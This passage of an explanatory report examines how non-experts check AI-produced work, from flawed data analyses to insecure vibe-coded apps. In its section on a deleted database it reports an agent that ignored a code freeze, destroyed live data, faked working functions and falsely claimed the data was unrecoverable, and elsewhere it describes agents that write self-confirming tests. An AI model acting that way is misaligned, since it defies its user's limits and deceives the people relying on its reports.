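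This explanation fits the results but is based on very few people. If alternatives made no difference in the pricing task, a gap as large as 8 to 4 would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The comparison with the original text is even weaker because the second survey used newly generated analyses. Numbered steps also made a substantial difference to only this flaw.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried other summaries with 12 technology workers who checked an AI agent's finished answers. The workers recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different questions, which may explain part of the gap. Workers who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable,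 much as the marketing associate had.

Buyers without expertise can judge an AI's assumptions more easily than the steps of its analysis. For example, one agent calculated the price of museum memberships on the assumption that the buyer didn't want to bring guests, and the buyer knows whether that is true. But when Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface that included requirements and assumptions, another 12 people who used it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. They were also more confident in the answers when they missed an error.

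### Explanations that persuade

The managers depended entirely on the AI's explanation, and explanations can make readers less critical. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI-written explanation.

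People with the explanation worked quickly but were less likely to detect wrong answers. With the paragraphs, they also worked quickly and judged about as accurately as with the whole article, although the whole article may be better for complex answers. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm, but a supplier that explains its own work usually defends it too.

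A shop owner can check each claim in an AI's analysis of her sales against the till records behind it. *Vibe Analysis* (2026) describes how 18 data visualisation practitioners check analyses from language models. Five compare a few data points with the source, and five look at summary figures such as the lowest and highest values. The shop owner can do both. The lowest month in her sales table is likely to be the one when she closed for repairs, so looking at the lowest value would lead her to a mistake she might otherwise miss.

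### Old errors and lasting habits

Llama 3.1 is now an old model, so the surveys are weak evidence of how often current AI agents make these particular mistakes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) found that the most common type of error in AI-written research reports varied with the model's capability, although it didn't test this in a controlled experiment. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real results that the agents had attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. A buyer who only checks that a number exists somewhere in the agent's files would accept almost all of them, so the buyer has to trace each number to the result it is supposed to describe.

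The readers' habits may last longer. In the 2026 studies, people again trusted a process that looked reasonable and didn't compare the text with the numbers, even though most of them knew more about technology or data than the marketing managers did.

Virk and Liu can't say how often managers would accept flawed work in practice, because participants listed flaws instead of accepting or refusing each analysis. Every analysis was flawed, so the surveys also can't show how often managers would reject sound work. Managers might notice more in data from their own company, and they could question the AI, as users who steer an agent during the work can. But the researchers had made sure that the explanations matched the code, which nobody does for an ordinary buyer. When Ma and colleagues planted two places where the code didn't do what the text claimed, none of their 20 reviewers noticed.

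Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they did it at least sometimes, and 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. A marketing manager who checks only in those cases may not notice that an analysis leaves out holidays, because the results don't look suspicious.

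Respondents disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes. They preferred advice to check the results, and some wanted to know exactly how. The marketing managers got a general warning. Telling them to list the holidays in those 27 weeks and look for each one in the analysis would have given them a way to start checking.

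## Professionals who do unfamiliar work with an AI agent

The marketing managers saw each analysis only after the AI had finished it. People who take part in the work can question and change it along the way, so they should be better able to judge the result. Ma and colleagues also studied this. Before the 20 employees reviewed the analysis of Copilot use described in the last section, each spent 30 minutes building a different analysis with an AI agent.

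Five designers, five product managers, five software engineers and five data scientists had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company. The task came from a real hiring assessment for data scientists, who had several days and no AI. The participants had half an hour and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, running the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had to produce a notebook (a document that combines code, results and text) that recommended a method, showed the code working, gave example predictions and discussed what using the system in practice would involve.

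Participants received data on office habits, such as weekly hours of meetings and email. They were told that the data didn't record who had left, and that dealing with this gap was part of the task. An acceptable answer was to invent a plausible rule for who counted as a leaver, use it to demonstrate the system, and warn that the results were not evidence about real departures.

### Predicting a definition

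The agent tended to fall into an error called label leakage, in which the information given to a predictive model already contains the answer. Suppose the agent decides that anyone who works over 50 hours a week and spends over 20 of them in meetings counts as a leaver. It then trains a model to predict leavers from working hours and meeting hours. The employees here are made up:

| Employee | Hours worked | Hours in meetings | Label under the rule | Model's prediction | What really happened |
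|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 24 | Leaver | Leaver | Not recorded |
| B | 52 | 12 | Stayer | Stayer | Not recorded |
| C | 41 | 22 | Stayer | Stayer | Not recorded |
| D | 58 | 27 | Leaver | Leaver | Not recorded |

The model is right every time because it only has to learn the agent's own rule. If employee B resigned last month, the accuracy would still be 100%. Testing the model on employees held back from training doesn't expose the problem either, because the same rule determines which of them count as leavers.

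When Ma and colleagues gave the agent the whole task in a single prompt in trial runs, it made this error by default and reported accuracy of around 90% or more. Of the 15 participants who got as far as training a model, 11 had the error in their notebooks, and none of the 11 noticed it.

Predicting a later week's label from earlier weeks' data would remove the circularity, but the label would still be a guess about who leaves. The company would need its personnel records to learn anything about real departures.

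People can see that something is wrong without knowing statistics. The data don't show who left, yet the notebook includes a claim to predict who leaves with great accuracy. A manager who asked the agent "How do you know who left?" would have come very close to finding the error. But after the session, three of the eight participants with the most data science experience and five of the other 12 couldn't say whether the data recorded departures, although they had read the answer in the instructions.

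The accuracy figure may not have looked suspicious to them. If one employee in ten leaves, a forecast that nobody will leave is 90% accurate, just as the clerk in the missile example was right in most weeks without predicting a launch. Readers may take 90% as a sign of a good model if they don't know this, or as an ordinary result if they do.

### Who understood the result

Ma and colleagues sorted participants into experts and novices by their answers to a questionnaire about their data science skills, rather than by job title. The eight experts were the study's five data scientists, two product managers and a software engineer. After the main task, the researchers tested whether participants could explain which model they had used, the definition of a leaver, what information the model used, what was missing from the data and whether the result was circular. They also scored each notebook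 for completeness and for validity, which covered the handling of the missing information, the definition of a leaver, leakage and model testing.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain what information the model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Recognised the circularity in their own work | 2 | 0 |
| Leakage in notebooks with a trained model | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
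| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Finished code with example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |

Experts understood much more than novices on average, but their notebooks were only slightly more valid and were finished less often. No novice scored above 60% for understanding, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of these three, a data scientist, divided the work among three more AI agents, didn't look at their intermediate steps and ran out of time before he could review the result.

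The seven people who scored highest on understanding had notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the other 11 whom the researchers could score. Two designers met every requirement for completeness but scored zero on understanding. A data scientist who understood everything he had built had a notebook that was 12.5% complete.

Part of this gap may come from the scoring. The researchers left out questions about stages that a participant never reached, so someone who stopped early had less to explain. A short, simple notebook is also easier to understand than a long one. The same rule applied to validity, so some unfinished notebooks were scored on only a few items. People with high understanding averaged 62% for validity and the rest 51%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

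### Approving steps and deciding them

The researchers also watched recordings of the sessions to see who had made the decisions. They rated each participant's involvement from 1, where the agent did everything, to 5, where the person was fully involved throughout. Involvement correlated strongly with understanding (rank correlation 0.73) and negatively with completeness (−0.59). A rank correlation runs from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the two are identical.

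The difference in involvement was visible from the first few minutes:

| How participants began | People | Experts among them | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the instructions into the agent | 9 | 3 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and divided up the task | 5 | 4 | 18% | 65% |

Experts who explored the data formed their own idea of what it contained before telling the agent what to do. Novices more often let the agent propose something and accepted it. One product manager said he would have given the agent much more direction if he had had an opinion of his own.

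Label leakage shows why approval is a weak form of participation. Suppose the agent asks for permission at every stage. It proposes to treat long hours and many meetings as signs that somebody will leave, then to use working hours and meetings to make predictions, and finally to measure how accurate the predictions are. A novice could sensibly approve all three steps. The fault is that the first two use the same columns, which a person who judges each step separately may never notice. A person who had chosen the definition of a leaver would at least recognize those columns when the agent proposed to make predictions from them.

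Reading the agent's work carefully was not enough to ensure a valid result either. Two designers tried to read most of what the agent wrote, and each of their notebooks scored 38% for validity. One of them admitted that she couldn't really pick out problems but would keep reading.

Some novices asked the agent to check its own work. One had several agents criticise each other's work. Another, a senior designer, sent only two prompts in the session. In the first, he pasted in the instructions and asked for a plan, and in the second, he asked whether the prototype included everything required. Both novices submitted complete notebooks with label leakage. A check against the list of required outputs could confirm that the notebook contained an accuracy figure, but not that the figure was valid.

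The same designer had said beforehand that he led his work with AI agents, a 4 on the five-point scale, but the researchers rated his session a 2. Novices overestimated their involvement by about one point on average. Seven of the 12 overestimated it and none underestimated it. Among the experts, three overestimated and five underestimated. The comparison is slightly unfair because participants had described their usual work, not an unfamiliar, timed task. Still, a colleague's assurance that they "worked closely with the AI" is weak evidence of who made the decisions.

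In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), people fixing faulty database queries also differed in how much of the work they handed to a language model. Some treated it as a teaching assistant, asking for help understanding the fault so they could reason through the problem themselves. Others used it more like a calculator. One said that, being busy, they would probably just paste in the query and let the model find the error.

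### Decisions that need no data science

Clients who commission software from a human firm can contribute a lot without being able to program, and the same should hold for someone working with an AI agent. A personnel manager who knows nothing about statistics could decide whether a model that predicts which employees will leave should cover dismissals or only resignations, and how many months' warning would be useful. She would probably also know that her department keeps a list of everyone who has left, which matters more to the project than the choice of algorithm and which the agent can't discover from the data.

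An agent could help by pointing out where it needs such knowledge. *MUSE* (2026) tested a system that warns people about likely mistakes while they steer a data science agent. Participants succeeded in 90% of tasks with each of the two versions that gave warnings, and in 50% with a version that gave none. The most common mistake, at 56%, was an unchecked assumption about the data's structure or contents. But users paid less attention to warnings about the meaning of the data and the subject matter, revising the work after two of them and asking a question about one. These are often the warnings that a buyer without technical skills is best able to answer.

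The timing of a review may matter too. In the tasks without AI, participants first edited a plan for analysing Copilot use and then criticised a finished notebook. Twelve of the 20 objected to the plan's exclusion of people who didn't use Copilot, but only five objected to the same exclusion in the notebook. Some may not have wanted to repeat themselves, and the differences were much smaller for the other flaws that appeared in both documents. Still, a bad decision is plausibly easier to notice in a plan, before pages of code and charts surround it, and it takes less work to change at that point.

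Charts can hide a weak result. The notebook in the review task showed its three near-zero correlations as a bar chart. The charting software had automatically stretched the scale, which made the bars look very different from each other. Only three of the 20 participants noticed. A reader can catch this by checking the numbers on the axis before looking at the bars.

### Confidence and quality

Before the session, participants answered four questions about how much they trusted AI agents and how comfortable they were delegating to them. Those who trusted agents more were more confident afterwards that their work was good, with a rank correlation of 0.68. They also found the task more engaging (0.62), were more satisfied with how they had used the AI (0.53) and thought they had been more successful (0.45). But trust was not clearly related to how complete or valid the notebooks were.

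The designer with the least trust in AI gave herself the lowest possible marks for success, confidence and understanding, although her notebook was 63% complete. Her doubts were reasonable, since she was one of the two careful readers who scored 38% for validity. But they didn't help her find the faults, and she said she felt uncomfortable asking the agent to do something she couldn't do herself. An employer who asked participants how confident they were would have learned more about their attitude to AI than about the quality of their work.

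### What involvement costs

The people who began by exploring the data completed, on average, less than a fifth of the task in half an hour. That is a poor result if somebody needs the prototype within hours, but if they had the several days that job applicants got, an extra half-hour of exploration would hardly matter and might save time later. One data scientist said that when an AI builds the whole thing, he finds it hard to go back, because he hasn't explored the data himself and doesn't know where to look. The study stopped after 30 minutes, so it can't show whether his slower start would have helped him later.

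People also don't gain expertise quickly by being involved in the work. One designer spent the session asking good questions, including how to treat employees who haven't left yet but might leave later. By the end he had built almost nothing and couldn't remember the details of the answers. He would probably have been better off hiring a data scientist for an hour.

Ma and colleagues rightly present their findings as ideas for larger studies to test. Their 20 volunteers all came from one company, did one task with one agent, and rated their own expertise. Even the novices worked for a technology company, so most buyers would probably find the task harder. Participants also chose how to work, and those who stayed involved were mostly experts, who might have understood the result better anyway. To find out whether involvement itself improves judgement, researchers would have to randomly assign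 people either to make the main decisions or to hand them over, and compare how many flawed analyses each group accepts.

### When checking is worth the effort

Skipping a check can be a sensible choice. The formal model by Huang and colleagues describes a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system. If she delegates, she chooses how much effort to spend on checking. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. When she catches an error, she redoes the task by hand. The chance that delegated work ends up correct is therefore

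chance the AI is right + (chance the AI is wrong × chance she catches the error × chance she gets it right by hand)

Workers differ in how quickly they can do the task and how good they are at catching errors. In the paper's numerical illustration, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Success is worth 8 to the worker, failure costs her 6, and checking with full effort costs 1. For a quick worker, doing the task by hand also costs 1. Her expected payoff from working by hand is

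0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 3.5

If she delegates without checking, it is

0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1

She should delegate only if checking adds more than 0.4 to her payoff, after subtracting the effort it takes. Whether it does depends on how many errors she can catch. The paper's formulas give these results for two workers who are nearly identical:

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI errors she would catch with full effort | 40% | 42% |
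| Payoff from working by hand | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Best payoff from delegating | 3.46 | 3.52 |
| What she does | Everything by hand | Delegates everything, with 76% of full checking effort |
| Chance of a correct result | 75% | 74.3% |

A difference of two percentage points in checking ability changes how the worker does the whole job. The better checker delegates and produces slightly worse work, because the effort she saves makes up for the extra errors for her. Her employer has more at stake in the result and bears less of the burden of her effort, so the switch lowers its payoff, from 7.20 to 7.06 in the illustration.

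The jump is sharp because the worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of work she delegates, so she does best by delegating everything or nothing. When Huang and colleagues made each additional bit of delegation more costly than the last, some workers delegated part of the work and the change was smoother. The jump applies only to the choice between working by hand and delegating. Among people who delegate anyway, checking starts at zero and rises gradually with ability. For a slower worker, whose cost of doing the task by hand is 2.5, some checking becomes worthwhile once she could catch about 26% of errors with full effort.

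A better AI system can make the results worse. Suppose a quick worker would catch at most 17% of the AI's errors. When the AI is right 65% of the time, she works by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating without checking gives her 3.8, compared with 3.5 from working by hand, so she delegates and her success rate falls to 70%. This happens even though she hasn't overestimated the AI or forgotten to check. If workers do overestimate it, the model predicts even more delegation and worse results.

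Huang and colleagues use data on clinicians who read chest X-rays to show how an employer could estimate these quantities. One clinician got 17 of 38 cases entirely right alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 14. With help, the clinician took about a third less time. The results fit a pattern of faster but slightly worse work, though the difference of two cases could easily be chance. The researchers present the example as an illustration, not a test of their theory.

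The model fits a lay buyer less well than it fits a clinician. The shop owner can't produce a statistical forecast by hand, so when she catches an error, she can't fix it herself as the model assumes. She can send the forecast back or pay someone else to correct it. If the AI agent can produce a corrected version for a few dollars, both catching errors and learning how to catch them become more valuable to her.

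### When everyone expects others not to check

The workers in this model decide alone, but people in an organisation rely on each other's work. Hila analyses this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish although both would do better by cooperating. The paper gives no numerical payoffs, so suppose two analysts use each other's figures. Each set of figures that its author has checked is worth 2 to both of them, and checking costs the author 3. The table shows one analyst's payoff:

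| | Her colleague checks | Her colleague doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| She checks | 1 | −1 |
| She doesn't check | 2 | 0 |

She gains 1 by not checking, whatever her colleague does. The same is true for her colleague, so neither checks and both get 0. Each would have got 1 if both had checked.

Hila argues that handing in unchecked AI work can spread through a whole population of users. Once most people do it, those who still check look slow and come under pressure to stop, which he calls delegation lock-in. People who no longer check may also lose the ability to do so. This could still change if errors become so common that nobody can tell good work from bad.

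Small teams may have an easier problem if everyone does best when they all follow the same standard, such as always stating what the AI did and where each figure came from. Once the team has agreed on the standard, nobody gains by breaking it, so a conversation may be enough. If skipping the check always benefits the person who skips it, an agreement won't hold by itself, and Hila looks to institutions for rules, audits and penalties.

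Huang and colleagues similarly find that paying workers for checking makes them check more, provided the employer can observe the checking. But in the attrition study, the two designers who read through the agent's work would have earned such a payment even though their reading didn't lead to valid notebooks. An employer would do better to reward people for finding errors planted in the work.

Neither problem fully applies to the shop owner, who loses her own money if she orders too many coats. The dilemma is more serious for an employee writing a report for someone else to use.

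### Testing the models

The attrition study offers some support for the idea that people who are better at checking work also check more. Only four participants gave the agent specific, critical guidance when they reviewed its work, and all four were experts. However, three other experts reviewed the work only superficially. The questionnaire also combined skill at doing data science with skill at judging it, which are separate abilities in the model by Huang and colleagues.

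The study can't show whether behaviour changes abruptly at a certain level of ability. Participants were told to use the agent, so they had no real choice between delegating and working by hand. A sample of 20 people would also be too small to locate a threshold.

Hila's account assumes that people keep their habits until they notice errors. Only four of the 20 participants changed their view of the role AI agents can play in their work after the session, which fits this assumption because people who had missed the leakage had no reason to reconsider. But each participant worked for only half an hour, which is too short to form a habit, and worked alone, without pressure from colleagues. A test of lock-in would have to follow teams for months and record how much time members spend checking as their colleagues speed up.

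To test for the jump, researchers could train people to catch more errors and see whether each person suddenly switches to delegating. This would be more informative than measuring how many planted errors each person already catches and comparing who chooses to delegate. Even if the theory is right, the share who delegate might rise gradually across the group, because people also differ in how fast they work and how much a failure would hurt them, so each would switch at a different point.

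## People who cannot program and order apps from AI

People who can't program can now get a working app by describing it to an AI, which programmers call vibe coding. Suppose the shop owner wants to let her customers reserve coats online and see their past orders. She types this into a service such as Lovable or Replit, where an AI agent plans the app, writes the code, sets up a database and shows her a preview. She tries it and describes what she wants changed, and the agent revises the code. When she is satisfied, she presses a button to publish the app.

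A buyer who cannot program could open the code, but it wouldn't help her much. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 apps for which AI agents had written at least 90% of the code. The median app had over 8,000 lines of code in 100 files and took about eight days to make. Lovable reported over 100,000 new apps a day in early 2026.

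The obvious way to judge an app is to try it. The shop owner can see whether the pages look right, whether a reservation reaches her order list and whether the total is correct. She can't see who else can read the order list, or whether she could recover it after a mistake. She also can't see at first how much upkeep the app will need, because it relies on other people's software, which needs security updates long after the agent has finished. A preview, like CGI Federal's demonstrations of HealthCare.gov, shows what happens when one person uses the app as intended.

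### Running the code and hoping

People who can program often judge AI-written code in much the same way. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 accounts by researchers, mostly at US universities, of a task they had done with AI. The researchers described how they had decided whether the result was acceptable:

| Method | Share of accounts |
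|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart it produced | 16.2% |
| Used unit tests or a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to review it | 2.0% |

Some respondents used several methods, and some may have done checks that they didn't mention. Most used ChatGPT, and they answered in July and August 2025, so habits may have changed since. They also had a median of six years' programming experience, and a shop owner who cannot program has fewer methods to choose from.

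Respondents' confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to which methods they used or how many. It was more closely related to how much they trusted the AI tool and how confident they were that they could do the task alone. Respondents with less than about four years' experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves.

One respondent made two small data files for which they could easily work out the answer, then ran the code on them. This needs no programming, so the shop owner can do the same by entering five orders she has added up by hand, then changing one and checking whether the total changes correctly.

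### A deleted database

A buyer can try an app and still wrongly conclude that it works. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent over 100 hours in July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent. According to Gizmodo, the agent created a fake algorithm that made the app appear to work.

On 18 July, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the app's entire live database. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody was supposed to change anything. SaaStr later wrote that the agent kept making changes despite 11 warnings in capital letters, and ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. The agent could do this because the preview and the live app shared one database, which Lemkin had never imagined they would.

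The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore it. Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback did work. The Stack quoted a Replit guide that described a rollback covering database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents, according to TechTarget.

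The agent also told Lemkin that it had "panicked instead of thinking", Tom's Hardware reported. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour without any record of the cause. A log of the commands it ran would be better evidence. Lemkin depended on the agent for information about the app, and it misled him by making a broken function appear to work and by describing recoverable data as lost. If he had believed the data was lost, he might have given up on restoring it.

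Masad called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and, according to NDTV, promised to investigate what had happened. Replit began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing the code. Lemkin kept using the service. SaaStr later described more than ten live apps built this way, which people had used over 750,000 times.

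*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a research survey, found that most defences and tests are still designed for AI assistants that only make suggestions, which a programmer can reject before they do harm. Lemkin's agent had direct access to live data, so he learned of its mistake only after the data was gone.

### Databases that strangers could read

Lemkin at least knew something had gone wrong, but an app can leak its customers' data and still work perfectly. Deng and colleagues cite an official vulnerability record from 2025, CVE-2025-48757, about websites built with Lovable. Attackers could read users' data on these sites without logging in. The record lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

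The fault was in the sites' row-level security, the database rules that control which records each person may see. In the shop owner's app, each customer's page might correctly show only her own orders. But if the database has no such rules, a stranger can send a request straight to it and receive everyone's orders.

Deng and colleagues randomly sampled 200 live web apps from their collection to find out how common such faults are. AI systems searched the code for vulnerabilities, and two researchers checked whether each one was exploitable. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91% of the apps had at least one. In 64% of the apps, people could see or do things they had no right to. One app, for a healthcare provider, exposed a large amount of customer information.

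The code for all of these apps was public, and some of their makers may have been experienced programmers, so the figures might differ for apps ordered by complete novices. More than half of the vulnerabilities came from a missing protection that the user hadn't mentioned in the request, and a novice is unlikely to mention it either.

### Code that works and code that is safe

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, used a test called SusVibes to measure how often AI-written code works but isn't secure. They chose features of open-source software that human programmers had once written with a security flaw and later fixed. For each of 186 tasks, they removed the feature and asked an AI agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention the flaw. They ran one set of tests to check whether the feature worked and another to check whether the flaw had returned.

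SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent that produced the most working code, completed 57.0% of the tasks correctly but only 11.8% both correctly and securely. In one task, it wrote a password check that accepted correct passwords and rejected wrong ones, but responded faster in some cases than in others. Ordinary users wouldn't notice the difference, but an attacker could time the responses to discover which usernames existed.

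Newer models do better. Endor Labs, a company that sells code security tools, runs an adapted version of SusVibes. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* gives results up to May 2026, and Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, adds two models from September. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
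|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 87.2% | 36.9% | 58% |

The first row isn't fully comparable with the others. Endor Labs discards results when it finds that an agent copied or remembered the known fix, and the September scores also leave out tasks with unreasonably strict security tests. When Endor Labs ran SWE-agent with the same Claude model in February 2026, 55.3% of the code worked and 7.8% was also secure, so the improvement since then is probably real. Veracode, another security company, found no such progress in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), where models' pass rate on its own tests had stayed at about 55%, but that update came out before the two September models.

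A buyer who accepts every feature that works may not benefit much from this progress. Out of 100 features ordered from the 2025 agent, she would accept 57, about 45 of them insecure. With Fable 5.1 she would accept 87, about 50 of them insecure. The newer model writes secure code far more often, but many features that she would have seen fail with the older agent now work and have security flaws that she won't notice.

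These rates are too pessimistic for an ordinary app, because Zhao and colleagues chose features that human programmers had got wrong. A page showing a shop's opening hours has few places for such mistakes, but the shop owner's app has logins and customer records, so it needs several of the protections that agents often omit.

### Tests written by the supplier

An agent can also write tests, which are small programs that run parts of the app and compare the results with the expected ones. The agent may then report that all 40 tests have passed. This is not an independent inspection, because the agent chose what to test and which results to expect.

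Suppose the agent doesn't account for one customer trying to open another's order. It writes a page that displays any order whose number appears in the web address. It also writes a test in which Anna logs in, opens her own order and sees the correct coat. The test passes even though other customers can open Anna's order too, because the agent overlooked that case in the test as well as the page.

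Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that when an AI system writes both the code and the tests, the tests no longer provide independent evidence. The user has to check both the code and whether the tests reflect what she wanted. They recommend evidence that people can judge directly, such as visual previews and interactive summaries. However, a preview wouldn't reveal the problem with Anna's order unless somebody thought to open it from another account.

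Asking the agent to review its own work helps only a little. Deng and colleagues took 70 of the vulnerabilities they had found, restored each app to its state before the mistake and asked an agent to do the task again. They ran every version of the request three times for each vulnerability:

| Request | How often the vulnerability came back |
|---|---|
| Short request from a non-expert | 25.7% |
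| The same, plus a request to review the changes | 23.8% |
| The same, plus a request for code ready for production | 11.0% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

The shop owner can easily add "ready for production", meaning fit for real users, to every request, but a good deal of risk remains. She should be wary of copying technical instructions she doesn't understand, because the agent tended to follow them literally and use less judgement.

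The agent's messages are also worth reading. Across all versions of the experiment, the agent recognised the danger in about a fifth of the runs where the vulnerability came back, but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment. Before accepting the work, the buyer can ask the agent to fix whatever it warned about.

Tests are more useful if the buyer decides what should happen. The shop owner might write that the app must not let Ben open Anna's order or let two customers both reserve the last coat. The agent can turn these requirements into tests, but the owner should try each case herself at least once.

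### Two accounts and a wrong password

The shop owner can check for some of the most common faults in about 15 minutes. She should do this on her own app, before it holds any real customers' data.

1. Create two customer accounts, Anna and Ben, with different email addresses. Use a separate browser for each, so that both can stay logged in.
2. As Anna, reserve a blue coat and enter an invented home address that is easy to recognise.
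3. Open Anna's order and copy the web address of the page. It may end in an order number, such as 1042.
4. Paste the address into Ben's browser. The app should refuse to show the order. If Ben can see the blue coat or the home address, the app has failed.
5. Place an order as Ben, and try to open it from Anna's account by changing the number at the end of the address.
6. Log out of both accounts and try the same addresses again.
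7. Repeat the check with invoices, uploaded photographs and the page where the owner manages all the orders.

She should also try to log in as Anna with the wrong password. In one live app, Deng and colleagues found that the agent had left a note in the code to add password checking later and to let people in until then. Anyone who entered a registered email address could log in. An owner who tested only the right password would have thought the login worked.

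If the app fails, the agent can try to fix it, but the owner then needs to repeat the whole check. In one app, an agent protected new functions but left 11 older ones open. Repairs can also create new security holes. After a login error, another agent added a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code. A user who had complained about the error would have seen only that it was gone.

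A failure proves that the app is unsafe, but a pass is weaker evidence. Suppose, as a guess, that the check catches half of all apps with faulty access rules and never fails a sound one. If 64% of apps have such a fault, as in the sample of live apps, 32 out of 100 fail the check and 68 pass. Of those 68, 32 still have the fault, so a pass lowers the risk of a fault from 64% to 47%. Some faults will certainly escape, because Ben's browser can only request what the app's pages offer, while the Lovable attackers could access the database directly.

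### Safeguards that need no skill

Some protections work whether or not the buyer understands the code. The simplest is to keep test and live databases separate, since an agent that can reach only the test database can't delete real orders. According to SaaStr's account, this would have prevented Lemkin's loss. It doesn't depend on the agent following instructions, as his 11 warnings did. heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a news report from the time, says that Replit planned to introduce the separation automatically for all users. Separation doesn't protect live data from faulty code that the owner approves and publishes.

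Backups cover that case too, as Lemkin's recovery shows, although they can't undo a leak. They must include the customers' data as well as the code. Replit's current instructions let users restore a daily backup of a live database by choosing it from a list and typing a word to confirm. Data added since the backup isn't deleted, but users need the company's help to get it back. Before launch, the shop owner should practise by adding an invented order, waiting for a backup, deleting the order and restoring it, so that she already knows how if she loses real orders.

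Automatic security scans look for the faults that she can't see. The audit of the 200 live apps gives some idea of how well AI systems can find them. Four AI reviews of each app produced 2,125 distinct warnings about AI-written code, but only 56% were real vulnerabilities. Another AI agent then investigated each warning and tried a harmless attack on the live app. This left 1,287 warnings, of which 92% were real. The AI reviews also found 95.7% of the known flaws in a practice app, though that app is public and the models may have learned about some of them in training.

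A buyer should therefore prefer a scan that tries to exploit each fault over one that only lists suspicious code. This audit used about 40 minutes of computing time per app, so a quick scan on an app-building service may find much less. A lay buyer can't tell false warnings from real ones, but she can ask the agent to deal with all of them and then try the app's main functions again. Retesting matters because attention to security can stop code from working. When Zhao and colleagues told an agent which type of flaw to avoid, the share of its code that was both working and secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, but the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 55.4%.

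An expert can sort the real warnings from the false ones and test the database directly. There is less evidence that an expert would find many more faults after a thorough AI audit. Two outside security researchers reviewed 20 of the apps without seeing the audit's results, and the audit had already found everything they found. Human review is also expensive compared with AI-written code. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, estimates that one run of Endor Labs' benchmark created about $7,800 of review work, because nobody can tell which code is secure without reading all of it. Endor Labs sells an alternative to that work, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

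Whether the shop owner should pay for a review depends on what a leak would cost her. Suppose there is a 64% chance that her app has faulty access rules, a 90% chance that an expert would find the fault, and a 10% chance that somebody would otherwise exploit it, at a cost of $10,000. The review is then worth $576 (0.64 × 0.9 × 0.1 × $10,000), before counting any other faults it might reveal. If the expert charges more than that, she can instead reduce the possible loss by collecting less data. An app for reserving coats doesn't need home addresses, and if customers pay in the shop, it doesn't need card details.

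## The Remote Labor Index and the standard of a reasonable client

A program can test whether a login page rejects a wrong password, but somebody has to look at an animated advertisement or a plan for a new bathroom and decide whether a client would accept it.

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the same instructions that human professionals had followed to complete 240 projects. They then asked trained evaluators whether a "reasonable client" would accept the agents' work.

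### The projects

Each project has a brief that describes the work, input files to work from, and a human deliverable, which is what the professional produced. One brief is for five short animations of a new pair of earbuds, and its input files are pictures of the earbuds and their case. Other briefs are for a web game and an interactive map of national happiness scores.

Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, who received $41 on average for a sample of past work. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few were much larger, so the averages are 29 hours and $633.

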